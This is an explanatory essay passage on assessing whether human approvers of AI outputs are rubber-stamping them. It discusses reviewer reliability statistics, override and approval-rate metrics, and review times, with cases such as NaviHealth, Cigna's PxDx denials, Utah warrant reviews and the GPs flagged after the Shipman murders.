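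Hiding the outcome wouldn't make reviewers agree, either. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that reviewers of hospital records have good agreement on whether care harmed a patient but only fair agreement on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. Similarly, the insurer's staff may readily agree that the refusal was wrong but still disagree about whether the approver should have noticed.

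Hayward and Hofer (2001) studied this disagreement in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, whose subtitle places preventability "in the eye of the reviewer". They had doctors judge 111 deaths in US veterans' hospitals. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues, including Hofer, later reanalysed those reviews alongside reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales. All the reviewers were practising doctors trained in the method, yet the reliability of a single review was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British. This means that only about a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the deaths. The rest arose because some reviewers were consistently harsher than others and because reviewers also differed unpredictably over particular cases.

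In each country, reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of individual reviews. After the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, the figure was below 1% of deaths. Many "preventable" verdicts were therefore one reviewer's opinion of a case that an average reviewer would have judged differently.

Averaging several reviews makes the judgment more reliable. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), according to the Spearman–Brown formula. When *r* is 0.25, it takes three reviews to reach 0.5 and twelve to reach 0.8. An insurer could perhaps afford twelve reviewers for a dismissal, but not for every disputed claim.

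In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really*, Leape (2001) fiercely criticized Hayward and Hofer's work. He objected that 111 elderly veterans couldn't represent the country's patients, that many of the cases had only one review, and that counting deaths distracts from preventing the next one. His statistical objections weaken the estimate of how many deaths were preventable more than the finding that reviewers disagreed, since the British data gave nearly the same reliability. Leape also suspected that the reviewers, as doctors, wanted to show that medicine was safer than its critics believed. Claims handlers who review a colleague's work may likewise be inclined to excuse errors, while a manager who faces a lawsuit may be inclined to find them.

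### The organisation's share

The competent approver in the comparison gets the same information, time and authority as the real one, and the organisation controls all three.

Suppose the insurer expects each approver to review 40 claims in a seven-hour day, or ten and a half minutes each, and a proper reading of a complex file takes 20 minutes. A competent approver might read ten files fully, which leaves just over seven minutes for each of the other 30. She will pass errors in those 30 that a full reading would have revealed. The insurer can fairly ask whether she chose the right ten, but it can't fairly complain that she didn't read all 40 in full.

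An approver can lack authority even when the screen has an override button. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where an AI tool sees probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must complete extra documentation, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and is exposed to blame if the tool turns out to be right. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that relying on the machine becomes the rational choice under time pressure, productivity targets and deference to hierarchy. If so, training people to be more sceptical will achieve little while those conditions last.

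The starkest reported case comes from American health insurance. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, manages nursing-home care for insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public programme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million others in a database and predicts how long she will need to stay. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, for whom the algorithm predicted 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met the coverage criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

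NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that it did not use the tool to make coverage determinations, only as a guide to the care a patient might need. *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to UHC* (Blumenthal, 2025) records that other insurers have also denied that such tools made the final decision. But STAT's *Denied by AI* later reported that NaviHealth had set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who strayed from the projections risked dismissal. Public Citizen, a consumer group, adds that the target applied whether or not Medicare's rules justified more days.

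A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgement. If a company held one caseworker to it over 50 patients with Walter's forecast, the projected total would be 830 days and the allowance about eight, so one patient who needed nine extra days would exceed it. Walter's denial dates from 2019, and the reporting on her case doesn't establish what target, if any, the medical director had to meet.

A competent colleague under such a target would probably have signed the same denials, so most of the blame belongs to the people who set the target. That doesn't excuse everyone who signed, because doctors have duties to patients that an employer can't cancel, and a competent person who can't do the job properly can at least say so. Some NaviHealth employees raised concerns that the technology was replacing their medical judgement.

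### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to how the automated systems had shaped those mistakes.

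An approver fits this description well. She is the last person to handle the decision and often the only one whose name is on it, though a dozen people may have designed the screen, chosen the AI and set the quota. Toro-Tobon makes the same complaint about medicine, that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Neely (2026), commenting on the heart-sound trial in *A human in the loop is not a control*, calls an untested review step "a signature" and observes that the signer is left accountable for the machine's mistakes.

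The obvious reply is that people have no reason to check what they sign if they aren't responsible for it. If the insurer promised never to hold an error against an approver, and praised her for finishing early, she would soon learn to approve cases without checking them. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has said that making users feel accountable for their decisions can help reduce automation bias. This is plausible, though his mammography experiment didn't test it.

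The reply justifies holding an approver responsible for some errors, but not all. If she answers for the mistakes that a competent colleague would have caught, she has good reason to read the file. Making her answer for the laboratory report in the archive as well gives her no further reason to read what is on her screen. It might push her to search the archive for every claim, but if the insurer wants that, it can make the search part of her job and allow two minutes per claim, or 80 minutes a day for 40 claims.

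Elish's warning still applies to whoever runs the inquiry. The insurer designed the screen, set the quota and kept the logs, and it will also decide what a competent approver would have done. It has an interest in finding that she should have searched the archive.

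## What is rubber-stamping, and can approval rates or review times show it?

Rubber-stamping means approving a case without examining it. The insurer has no direct record of whether a reviewer examined a case. It knows what she approved and overrode, when she did so, and which of her errors have been found so far. Managers who suspect rubber-stamping usually check the log for how often she approves and how long she takes.

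### Measuring whether overrides track errors

In symbols, the measure J is

J = P(override | AI wrong) − P(override | AI right)

where the first term is the detection rate and the second is the false override rate. For the approver in the example of 1,000 complex claims, these were 60% and 5%, so her J is 0.55. A perfect approver would score 1.

Someone who approves everything overrides 0% of both kinds and scores 0. Overriding at random also scores 0, whatever the rate. For example, a colleague might receive the same 1,000 claims and override 105 chosen at random.

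| Approver | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Correct outputs overridden (of 900) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides everything | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| Overrides 105 claims by lottery | 10.5 on average | 94.5 on average | 0 |
| The approver in the example | 60 | 45 | 0.55 |

A dashboard of override rates would show 10.5% for both the approver who read the files and the colleague who chose which decisions to override by lottery.

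Researchers who pay online workers to label data have a similar problem, because some workers label at random to collect the fee. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as an annotator whose labels are unrelated to the true answers. For yes-or-no labels, they score an annotator by adding the share of truly positive items labeled correctly to the share of truly negative items labeled correctly, subtracting 1, and squaring the result. If a positive item is a case where the AI is wrong, and a positive label is an override, the number before squaring is J.

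Squaring the score gives a high value to an annotator who reliably chooses the wrong answer, because a computer can flip those labels and use them. An insurer has little use for an approver who mainly overrides correct outputs, so it should leave the score unsquared so that it stays negative.

Raykar and Yu contrast their score with accuracy, which depends on how common each kind of case is. On the insurer's routine claims, where the AI is wrong 1% of the time, someone who signs everything unread takes the right action in 99% of cases. The approver in the example, who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, takes the right action in about 95%. She might do more harm than good on these claims, since in every 1,000 she would reject about 50 correct outputs and catch 6 wrong ones. But her overrides are clearly related to the AI's errors, which can be seen from J but not from accuracy.

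J can also be interpreted in terms of how informative the approver's decision is about whether the AI was wrong. Before anyone reviews a complex claim, the AI's output has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the approver in the example overrides it, the chance rises to 60 in 105, or 57%, and if she approves it, the chance falls to 40 in 895, or 4.5%. With the lottery, the chance stays at 10% whether the output is overridden or approved.

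### Ability and willingness to override

An approver can have a low J because she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because she can but rarely acts on her suspicions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two causes. In this theory, "sensitivity" is her ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the "threshold" is the level of suspicion at which she acts.

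In the standard version of the theory, each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the approver. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, and the suspicions for wrong and right outputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For rates of 60% and 5%, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. The next table keeps that ability constant and changes only how suspicious the approver must be before she overrides.

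| Willingness to override | False override rate | Detection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 85% | 0.65 |
| As in the example | 5% | 60% | 0.55 |
| Low | 1% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Very low | 0.1% | 12% | 0.12 |

An approver in the bottom row sees exactly what the approver in the example sees, but she may have learned that every override means an hour of paperwork. Raykar and Yu mention a similar split into accuracy and bias, but their accuracy parameter equals (J + 1)/2, so it would fall along with J in this table.

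### Three approvers with a J near zero

Imagine three claims handlers who each approve almost every AI output, whether it is right or wrong. Carl clicks "approve" without opening the file. Dina reads every page on her screen, but the evidence of the AI's errors is in an archive she doesn't know about. Elif spots many of the errors, but she needs her supervisor's consent to override the AI, and she stopped asking after a dozen refusals.

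Only Carl is rubber-stamping in the ordinary sense. Warning Dina wouldn't help, because she already reads everything she has. Elif already knows how to spot errors, so she needs authority rather than training. J can't distinguish these three cases, and Raykar and Yu don't claim that it can. They say a spammer may be someone who doesn't look at the items, someone who doesn't understand the criteria, or software posing as a person.

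The law may treat the decisions of all three people as solely automated, although only one of them has neglected the job. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, under the ICO's draft guidance the person deciding should know what the system's output is based on and have real power to question or reject it. Carl's approvals fail that standard, Elif's very probably do, and Dina's may, depending on how well she understands the output.

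A positive J also doesn't prove that an approver examined every case. If she reads half her files with a J of 0.55 and signs the other half, which are similar, without reading them, her overall J is about 0.28. The recruiting manager in the ICO's case study, who read the green candidates' answers and only glanced at the red ones, might also have had a fairly high J.

In ordinary work, the insurer can't calculate J because it would need to know which outputs were wrong, including those the approver let through and nobody has discovered. Testing approvers with planted errors is one way around this. The insurer can, however, easily look up every approver's approval rate.

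### What an approval rate can show

If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, a perfect approver approves 99% of them. More generally, if *e* is the AI's error rate,

override rate = *e* × detection rate + (1 − *e*) × false override rate

A high approval rate may therefore come from a good AI, an inattentive approver, or both. Even a rate of 100% means little over a short period. A perfect approver of routine claims has a 37% chance of reviewing 100 of them without finding an error to override.

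The same reasoning shows how long a run of approvals must be before it becomes surprising. If an approver never overrides a correct output and has a detection rate of *d*, the chance that she approves *n* cases in a row is (1 − *ed*)ⁿ. The table shows the smallest *n* for which this chance falls below 5%.

| AI error rate | Perfect approver | Approver who detects 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 |
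| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

At 40 claims per working day, 299 claims take about a week and a half, and 4,992 take roughly half a year. As the AI gets better, the insurer needs far more approvals to learn anything from the absence of overrides.

If a good approver has under a 5% chance of approving a given number of claims in a row, the insurer still can't be 95% confident that someone who does so is a bad approver. If 100 perfect approvers each handle 299 routine claims, about five will approve every claim by luck alone. A manager who searches each person's whole history for their longest run will find even more approvers with a run that long.

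The calculation also requires the AI's true error rate, which the insurer should estimate from a random audit. If the insurer assumes an error rate of 1% when the real rate is 0.1%, an approver who detects 60% of errors has a 74% chance of giving 498 straight approvals, but her manager would calculate that chance as less than 5%. The AI's errors may also arrive in clusters, for instance after a faulty update, which makes long error-free stretches more common than the formula implies.

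False overrides complicate the calculation further. If the insurer's typical approver detects 60% of errors and overrides 5% of correct outputs, her chance of approving even 53 routine claims in a row is under 5%. An approver with a run of 53 probably differs from the typical one, but most likely because she makes fewer false overrides, which is not misconduct.

With enough cases, though, an unbroken run of approvals does become evidence. The AI makes about 50 errors in 5,000 routine claims. An approver who overrides none of those 5,000 outputs very probably has a detection rate below 6%, and her J can't be higher than her detection rate, but she might still be like Carl, Dina or Elif.

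An approval rate can also set a ceiling on detection when the approver overrides some cases. She can't catch more errors than the number of cases she overrides, so her detection rate is at most her override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If she overrides 3% of complex claims and the AI is wrong on 10%, she has caught at most 30% of the errors. The ceiling is useful only when the override rate is below the AI's error rate. In the lottery example the override rate is higher, so the calculation rules out nothing.

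### Fixed thresholds for overrides

A simpler rule, such as investigating anyone whose override rate falls below a set figure, can flag accurate approvers and miss inaccurate ones. Suppose the insurer sets the figure at 2%. On routine claims, a perfect approver overrides 1% and would be investigated, while someone who overrides a random 2% would not, despite missing 98% of the errors. On complex claims, the approver who overrides 3% would also not be investigated, despite missing at least 70% of the errors. Researchers have found that good and bad judges override an algorithm's recommendations about equally often.

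A threshold may also become outdated when the AI improves. If the AI's error rate on routine claims falls from 1% to 0.1%, a perfect approver will override one-tenth as many. A manager who looks only at the override rate can't tell whether the AI has improved or the approver has grown complacent.

On its website, the company iCentric calls a team's zero override rate over many months a red flag. This is good advice for a busy team. Ten people who each approve 40 routine claims a day would see about 24,000 in three months. At a 1% error rate, some 240 of those would be errors, so the team should have overridden at least one. But at the same error rate, a small team that handles 120 claims in six months has a 30% chance of seeing no errors. The Spanish supervisor AESIA therefore seems wise to name no minimum override rate in its guideline on human oversight.

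### US disability judges

In 2014 the US House Oversight Committee used a fixed threshold to identify alleged rubber-stamping by administrative law judges at the Social Security Administration, who hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. Its press release, *Oversight Report Finds Disability Programs' Rubber-Stamping Judges Waste Billions* (2014), labelled judges "red-flag" if they allowed more than 75% of claims. According to the committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* (2014), these judges put over 1.3 million people on the programme between 2005 and 2013. The allowance rate for all the judges was 65.8%.

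No AI was involved, but the case fits the definition of J. The agency had generally refused each applicant twice before the judge heard the appeal, so a judge who allowed a claim overrode the agency. The committee accused the judges of rubber-stamping because they overrode nearly every decision. Overriding can in principle be rubber-stamping, since a person who overrides every decision has a J of 0, just like a person who approves every decision.

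The threshold is weak because nobody knew how many of the refusals were wrong. Observer-Reporter describes one judge, Gerald Krafsur of Tennessee, who approved 99% of the cases he decided over the period. If 65.8% of the applicants before him deserved benefits, he must have approved at least 97% of those who didn't, and his J was at most 0.03. If 99% deserved benefits, he could have decided every case correctly. It is hard to believe that 99% did, but a judge who approved 76% is only about ten points above the overall figure, and a slightly different mix of applicants could account for that.

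The 1.3 million figure isn't a count of mistakes either. Even if the red-flag judges had allowed all 1.3 million claims, judges working at the overall rate would have allowed about 855,000 of them, assuming the cases were similar.

Krafsur and three other judges defended themselves at a committee hearing in June 2014. "I've seen their ailments, I've seen their pain, right in front of me," Krafsur said. This at least addresses the accusation in a report by the committee's Republican staff, who had inferred from high approval rates that the judges didn't follow proper procedures or hold meaningful hearings. He also said in written testimony, according to AP, that none of the thousands of cases he had heard was overturned because the applicant was not disabled. That is weaker support than it sounds, because applicants who win have no reason to appeal, so few people would have tested whether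 he approved too many claims.

The committee published better evidence later, in December 2014. *Oversight Report Finds Poor Decision-Making in Disability Program Could Cost Taxpayers Billions* (2014) describes 48 "focused reviews" in which the agency examined selected judges' decisions. Committee staff found that every review identified "numerous deficiencies". Reading decisions reveals more about a judge's conduct than counting them does. But the agency chose which judges to review, and without similar reviews of judges with ordinary allowance rates, nobody can tell how many of the deficiencies were peculiar to the selected judges.

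### What a review time can show

Review time may be better evidence than an approval rate because it relates more directly to what the approver did. If a careful reading of a complex claim takes 20 minutes and an approver signs 15 seconds after opening the file, she didn't read it carefully in those 15 seconds. A manager can conclude this without assuming anything about the AI's error rate. However, three ordinary habits can make review times misleading.

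- **Batch approval.** An approver compares ten claims from the same storm side by side for an hour, ticks ten boxes and clicks once. The software may record an hour for the first claim and zero seconds for the other nine.
- **Prior reading.** She studies a file on Monday and asks the customer for a receipt. The receipt arrives on Thursday, and she approves the claim 20 seconds after reopening it.
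- **Idle screens.** She opens a claim, goes to lunch, and approves it unread when she comes back. The log shows a review of 50 minutes.

An approver who reads files beforehand or approves them in batches can record very short review times even when her work is careful. Leaving a file open on an idle screen lengthens the recorded time, and an approver who knows that her manager monitors review times can do this deliberately. A very short time is therefore worth investigating, but a long one is almost no evidence of careful review.

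The insurer could reduce these problems by recording when she opens each document, adding up all her visits to a file, and treating a batch as one review. It could also divide the length of a shift by the number of claims signed, which is cruder but doesn't require timing individual cases. An approver who signs 400 claims in a seven-hour shift spends at most 63 seconds on each, on average, during that shift. Batching and idle screens can't raise that limit, but the approver may also have read some of the claims on earlier days.

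Some claims, however, need only a few seconds of review. The whole file may be a photograph of a cracked windscreen and an invoice for a new one. Before calling a review too short, the insurer has to know how long a competent colleague would spend on the same case.

### Rapid guessing in examinations

Educational testing has a more developed way of using response times. When an exam has no consequences for the people taking it, some of them stop trying and click through the questions, which researchers call rapid guessing. The response times for a question often form two peaks, a small one at a few seconds and a larger one around the time it takes to read and solve the problem. Researchers set each question's threshold for rapid guessing between its two peaks. A simpler rule sets the threshold at 10% of the average time for that question.

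Besides speed, the researchers check whether the fast answers are correct about as often as guesses would be, which is 25% of the time for a question with four equally tempting options. If the fast answers are correct much more often than that, some of the people who answered quickly evidently knew the answer.

An insurer could copy both steps by setting a time threshold for each type of claim and then auditing a random sample of the approvals that fall below it. Suppose it audits 500 complex claims that one person approved in under 20 seconds. If she wasn't examining them, about 10% should be wrong, which is the AI's error rate before review, so the insurer should find about 50 errors. If she was reviewing them as effectively as the approver in the example, it should find about 22, and chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

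The check works much less well on routine claims, because someone who blindly approves a good AI's outputs is nearly always right, unlike someone who guesses on an exam. In the same audit of 500, an approver who looked at nothing would leave about 5 errors and one who caught 60% would leave about 2. Those counts are too close to tell the two approvers apart.

Exams have other advantages. The software shows one question at a time, so the clock starts when the person first sees it, and everyone may face the same questions. An approver, however, can choose which claims to approve quickly. If she picks the easy ones, the audit will find few errors among them even if she never examined their contents. The insurer therefore has to compare the error rate among her quick approvals with the AI's error rate on the same kind of claim.

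### Search warrants in Utah

Utah's courts have unusually good data on how long judges take to review search warrant applications. Police officers apply through a system called e-Warrants, and a judge approves or rejects each application. According to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026), the system records when the officer submits the application, when the judge first opens it, and when the judge decides. The data came from more than 3,200 officers and nearly 120 judges and magistrates.

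*Unwarranted Warrants?*, by de Figueiredo and colleagues, covers over 33,000 warrant applications from three years. Judges approved 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds of opening it. After accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, the researchers suggested that judges had not read many of the approved warrants carefully or in full.

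The approval rates don't show rubber-stamping. If officers apply only when they have good grounds, an attentive judge will approve nearly everything. The gap between 93% and 98% also suggests some real review, because about one application in twenty succeeded only after resubmission. When a judge demands better evidence and gets it, the 98% figure counts the result like any other approval.

The review times are harder to dismiss. Half of the approved applications were at least 979 words long, which would take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a minute longer than the median review. A quarter were 564 words or shorter, but even 564 words would take more than two minutes at that speed, so the approvals within 60 seconds must include many applications that nobody read word by word in that time.

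This still doesn't prove that the judges failed to examine the applications. About a quarter of the approvals concerned motor-vehicle offences, for which the applications were much shorter than most. These may also have contained a lot of standard wording, and a judge familiar with that wording could reasonably skip to the facts about the driver. To find out whether judges did this, someone would have to compare reading times with the length of the new text alone.

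Members of the Utah judiciary disputed the study's conclusions, KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported in April. The report called three minutes the average review time, but it is the median, and the two can differ widely. Utah Public Radio's *Data* described earlier records of nearly 9,400 warrants that judges approved in the year from April 2017. More than half of those reviews took under three minutes, but a minority of long ones raised the average to about eight. Some of the long reviews may have been difficult cases, while in others the judge may have opened the application and then taken a phone call, and the timestamps don't show which.

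### Cigna's bulk denials

The shortest review times alleged in a real case are those at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software flags claims in which the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, and a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, signs the denials.

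Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx denials.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Several patients have since sued. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and could approve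 the denial if they agreed. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Besides the disputed 1.2 seconds, the accusation rests on a scorecard that ProPublica saw, according to which one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent eight hours rejecting claims on each of the roughly 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Batching wouldn't have given her more time, so if the scorecard is right, she can't have read the patients' medical records.

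Cigna's reply is, in effect, that she didn't need to. Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes, and if 50 claims pair the same test with the same unsuitable diagnosis, a doctor might need to read the policy only once to decide all 50. Whether the doctors were rubber-stamping then depends on what the review was supposed to include. Cigna's account is consistent, but it means the doctor adds very little, since the software has already compared the codes. ProPublica's sources said that the claims sent for denial lacked even the patient's race and gender, so a doctor who wanted to exercise medical judgement had little information to use.

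In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California considered insurance plans that promised a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna read that promise as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He added that, as alleged, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request and so couldn't even oversee the algorithm. He made no finding that the figure was accurate, because courts must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

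The same order dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, the court did this because the patients couldn't point to anything in their plans that required the company to cover their treatment. Claims about how Cigna made the decisions survived, so the lawsuit can go ahead on the allegation that nobody properly reviewed the denials, even though the patients have not shown that the denials were wrong.

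Three of the six named plaintiffs lost even those remaining claims because PxDx had not handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter and that the company's records contained none for these three people, who offered no evidence to the contrary. Anyone accusing an individual approver could make the same mistake by assuming that a bad decision went through the suspected process.

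The case is still far from a verdict. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked to move the deadline for the plaintiffs' class certification brief to 29 October 2026, and the existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Even if the patients win, the medical directors would not deserve most of the blame. Cigna built the process, chose what information the doctors saw, and sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Counting overturned denials would not have identified the most careless doctors, because only 5% of patients were expected to appeal, according to an estimate in one corporate document.

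## How do different case mixes distort comparisons between approvers?

If every wrongly denied patient had appealed and won, Cigna would have known exactly how many errors each doctor had approved. Ranking the doctors by that number could still have identified the wrong one as the worst. An approver can only approve the errors that reach her, and how many reach her depends on her case mix. Case mix is the makeup of the cases she receives, especially how often the AI is wrong on them and how hard its errors are to see.

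### How approvers come to receive different cases

Seniority is the most obvious reason that approvers' case mixes differ. A team leader with a disputed house fire to assign will usually give it to someone experienced. *Capturing complexity in clinician case-mix* (Halter, Joly and colleagues, 2018) measured a similar difference in English general practice. It compared 1,154 same-day consultations with GPs (family doctors) and 932 with physician associates, who have less medical training. About 44% of the GPs' patients fell into the "chronic" class, the second most serious of five, against 33% of the associates' patients. The complaint that brought a patient in was a poor guide to complexity, since 31% of all the patients moved up to a more serious class when the researchers also counted long-term conditions. A claim filed as "water damage" may similarly involve a disputed survey and two earlier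 claims.

Some organisations send outputs to a separate queue when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. If the confidence scores are accurate, 1,000 outputs rated 99% likely to be right contain about 10 errors, and 1,000 rated 80% likely contain about 200. An approver who reviews the second group therefore receives about 20 times as many errors as one who reviews the first, even if both groups contain the same type of claim.

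An approver's specialism and region also affect which cases they get. An approver who understands plumbing gets the burst pipes, and one who covers a flood-prone coast gets the floods.

Shifts can give approvers different case mixes even when nobody chooses who gets which case. For example, whoever works on Monday morning receives the weekend's storm claims. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes a hospital where most deaths happened in the morning, when failing organs had to resume work after sleep. Most nurses also worked in the morning, so most full-time nurses had more deaths during their shifts than outside them.

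Finally, approvers may work with different versions of the AI. Someone who took August off will have missed all the errors from a faulty update released that month. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in England where a rise in deaths led to suspicion of foul play. A statistician worked out when the rise began, and a neonatologist recognised the date as the one when the milk formula supplier had changed.

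### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Ana and Ben, the insurer's two approvers from the appeals example, now have new caseloads and a colleague called Cleo. Each of the three handles 1,000 claims. As before, the AI is wrong on 1% of routine claims and 10% of complex ones. We assume that nobody overrides a correct output and that every error they approve is later discovered. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

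| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 900 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Complex claims | 100 | 800 | 0 |
| AI errors received | 9 + 10 = 19 | 2 + 80 = 82 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 70% | 0% |
| Errors detected | 11.4 | 57.4 | 0 |
| Errors passed | 7.6 | 24.6 | 10 |
| Errors passed per 100 claims | 0.76 | 2.46 | 1.00 |

Ben is the best approver but has the worst raw rate. Cleo never looks at a claim but ranks second of three. A manager who acted on this ranking would warn Ben and perhaps give his queue to Cleo, who would pass all 82 errors in it.

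Ben is better than Ana on both kinds of claim. If both detect routine and complex errors equally well, Ana passes errors on 0.4% of her routine claims and 4% of her complex ones, while Ben passes them on 0.3% and 3%. He looks worse overall only because 80% of his claims are complex, compared with 10% of hers. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

A fourth colleague who overrode all 1,000 outputs would come top, because the ranking ignores false overrides.

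### When the better approver looks worse

Write *e* for the AI's error rate on an approver's cases and *d* for her detection rate. She passes errors on a share *e*(1 − *d*) of her cases. If approver B detects a larger share of errors than approver A, B will still have the higher raw rate whenever

*e*_B / *e*_A > (1 − *d*_A) / (1 − *d*_B)

The left side is the AI's error rate on B's cases divided by its error rate on A's. The right side is the share of errors A misses divided by the share B misses.

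| Better approver, compared with | AI error rates, as a ratio | Shares of errors missed, as a ratio | Does the ranking reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, with Ana | 8.2% / 1.9% = 4.3 | 40% / 30% = 1.3 | Yes |
| Ben, with Cleo | 8.2% / 1.0% = 8.2 | 100% / 30% = 3.3 | Yes |
| Ana, with Cleo | 1.9% / 1.0% = 1.9 | 100% / 40% = 2.5 | No |

Ana stays ahead of Cleo by a fairly narrow margin. If about 17% of Ana's claims were complex instead of 10%, the two would tie. Above that share, Cleo would have the best record of the three.

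Ben would have to detect 91% of the AI's errors on his own claims to match Ana's raw rate. Someone who handled only complex claims would have to detect 90% to match Cleo. Even the experts in the mammography experiment fell well short of 90%, so that may be more than an employer can expect of anyone.

Comparing detection rates, if the insurer could know them, would account for how many errors each approver receives but not for how hard those errors are to spot. Suppose Ana and Ben were equally skilled, each detecting 80% of routine errors and 50% of complex ones. With the caseloads above, Ana's overall detection rate would be 64% and Ben's 51%.

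### The doctors flagged after the Shipman murders

In 2000, a jury convicted Harold Shipman, an English GP, of murdering 15 patients. Investigators suspected that he had killed many more, perhaps as many as 250. The public inquiry commissioned researchers at Imperial College London to test whether monitoring death rates among GPs' patients could have caught him. Their method tracked how far deaths among each doctor's patients exceeded the expected number over time, and raised an alarm when the excess crossed a threshold. In a pilot covering 1,009 GPs, it flagged Shipman and 11 others.

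The inquiry asked local health bodies to investigate the other 11. *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality flagged up* (Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues, 2004) covered two of them in the West Midlands and traced much of the excess deaths to nursing-home patients. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) covered five more in West Sussex and came to a similar conclusion.

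Billett and colleagues first checked whether these doctors had more deaths because their patients were older. They applied the county's death rates for each sex and five-year age band to each doctor's list of patients. The five doctors' patients still died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the expected rate, with about 110 excess deaths out of 257.

They then looked at where the patients had died. Death rates tended to be higher for doctors with a larger share of their patients' deaths in nursing homes. The correlation was 0.95, but it comes from only five doctors, and nursing homes alone don't explain all five death rates. One doctor's patients died at 1.45 times the expected rate although only 10% of the deaths were in nursing homes, less than half the county's share. Another 54% were in residential homes. Together, the two kinds of home account for more than half of the deaths among each doctor's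 patients. People in care homes tend to be frailer than others of the same age, so a GP who looks after a large home will see more patients die.

Two other GPs also read the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five doctors had signed, and found no evidence of poor practice. But the notes were often thin, and in 39 cases neither reviewer was sure they would have signed the certificate. The reviewers also knew whom they were investigating.

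Billett and colleagues therefore call care-home residents only the "most likely explanation", and they warn that this explanation doesn't prove the care was good. The patient database didn't record who lived in a care home, so they couldn't work out whether residents were dying faster than expected. A doctor who neglected his care-home patients would also have had many deaths among them. For the same reason, the insurer can't clear Ben just because his claims are complex. It also has to know how many errors a competent colleague would have let through on the same claims.

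The monitoring did flag Shipman, though. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at an English hospital, estimates that it would have flagged him about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. According to the statement, the other 11 flagged doctors all worked in areas with more care homes than average. Even so, looking for one murderer among 12 doctors is much easier than looking among 1,009. A crude comparison can therefore be a sensible way to decide whose files to open first, as long as nobody treats it as proof of wrongdoing.

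### Lucia de Berk

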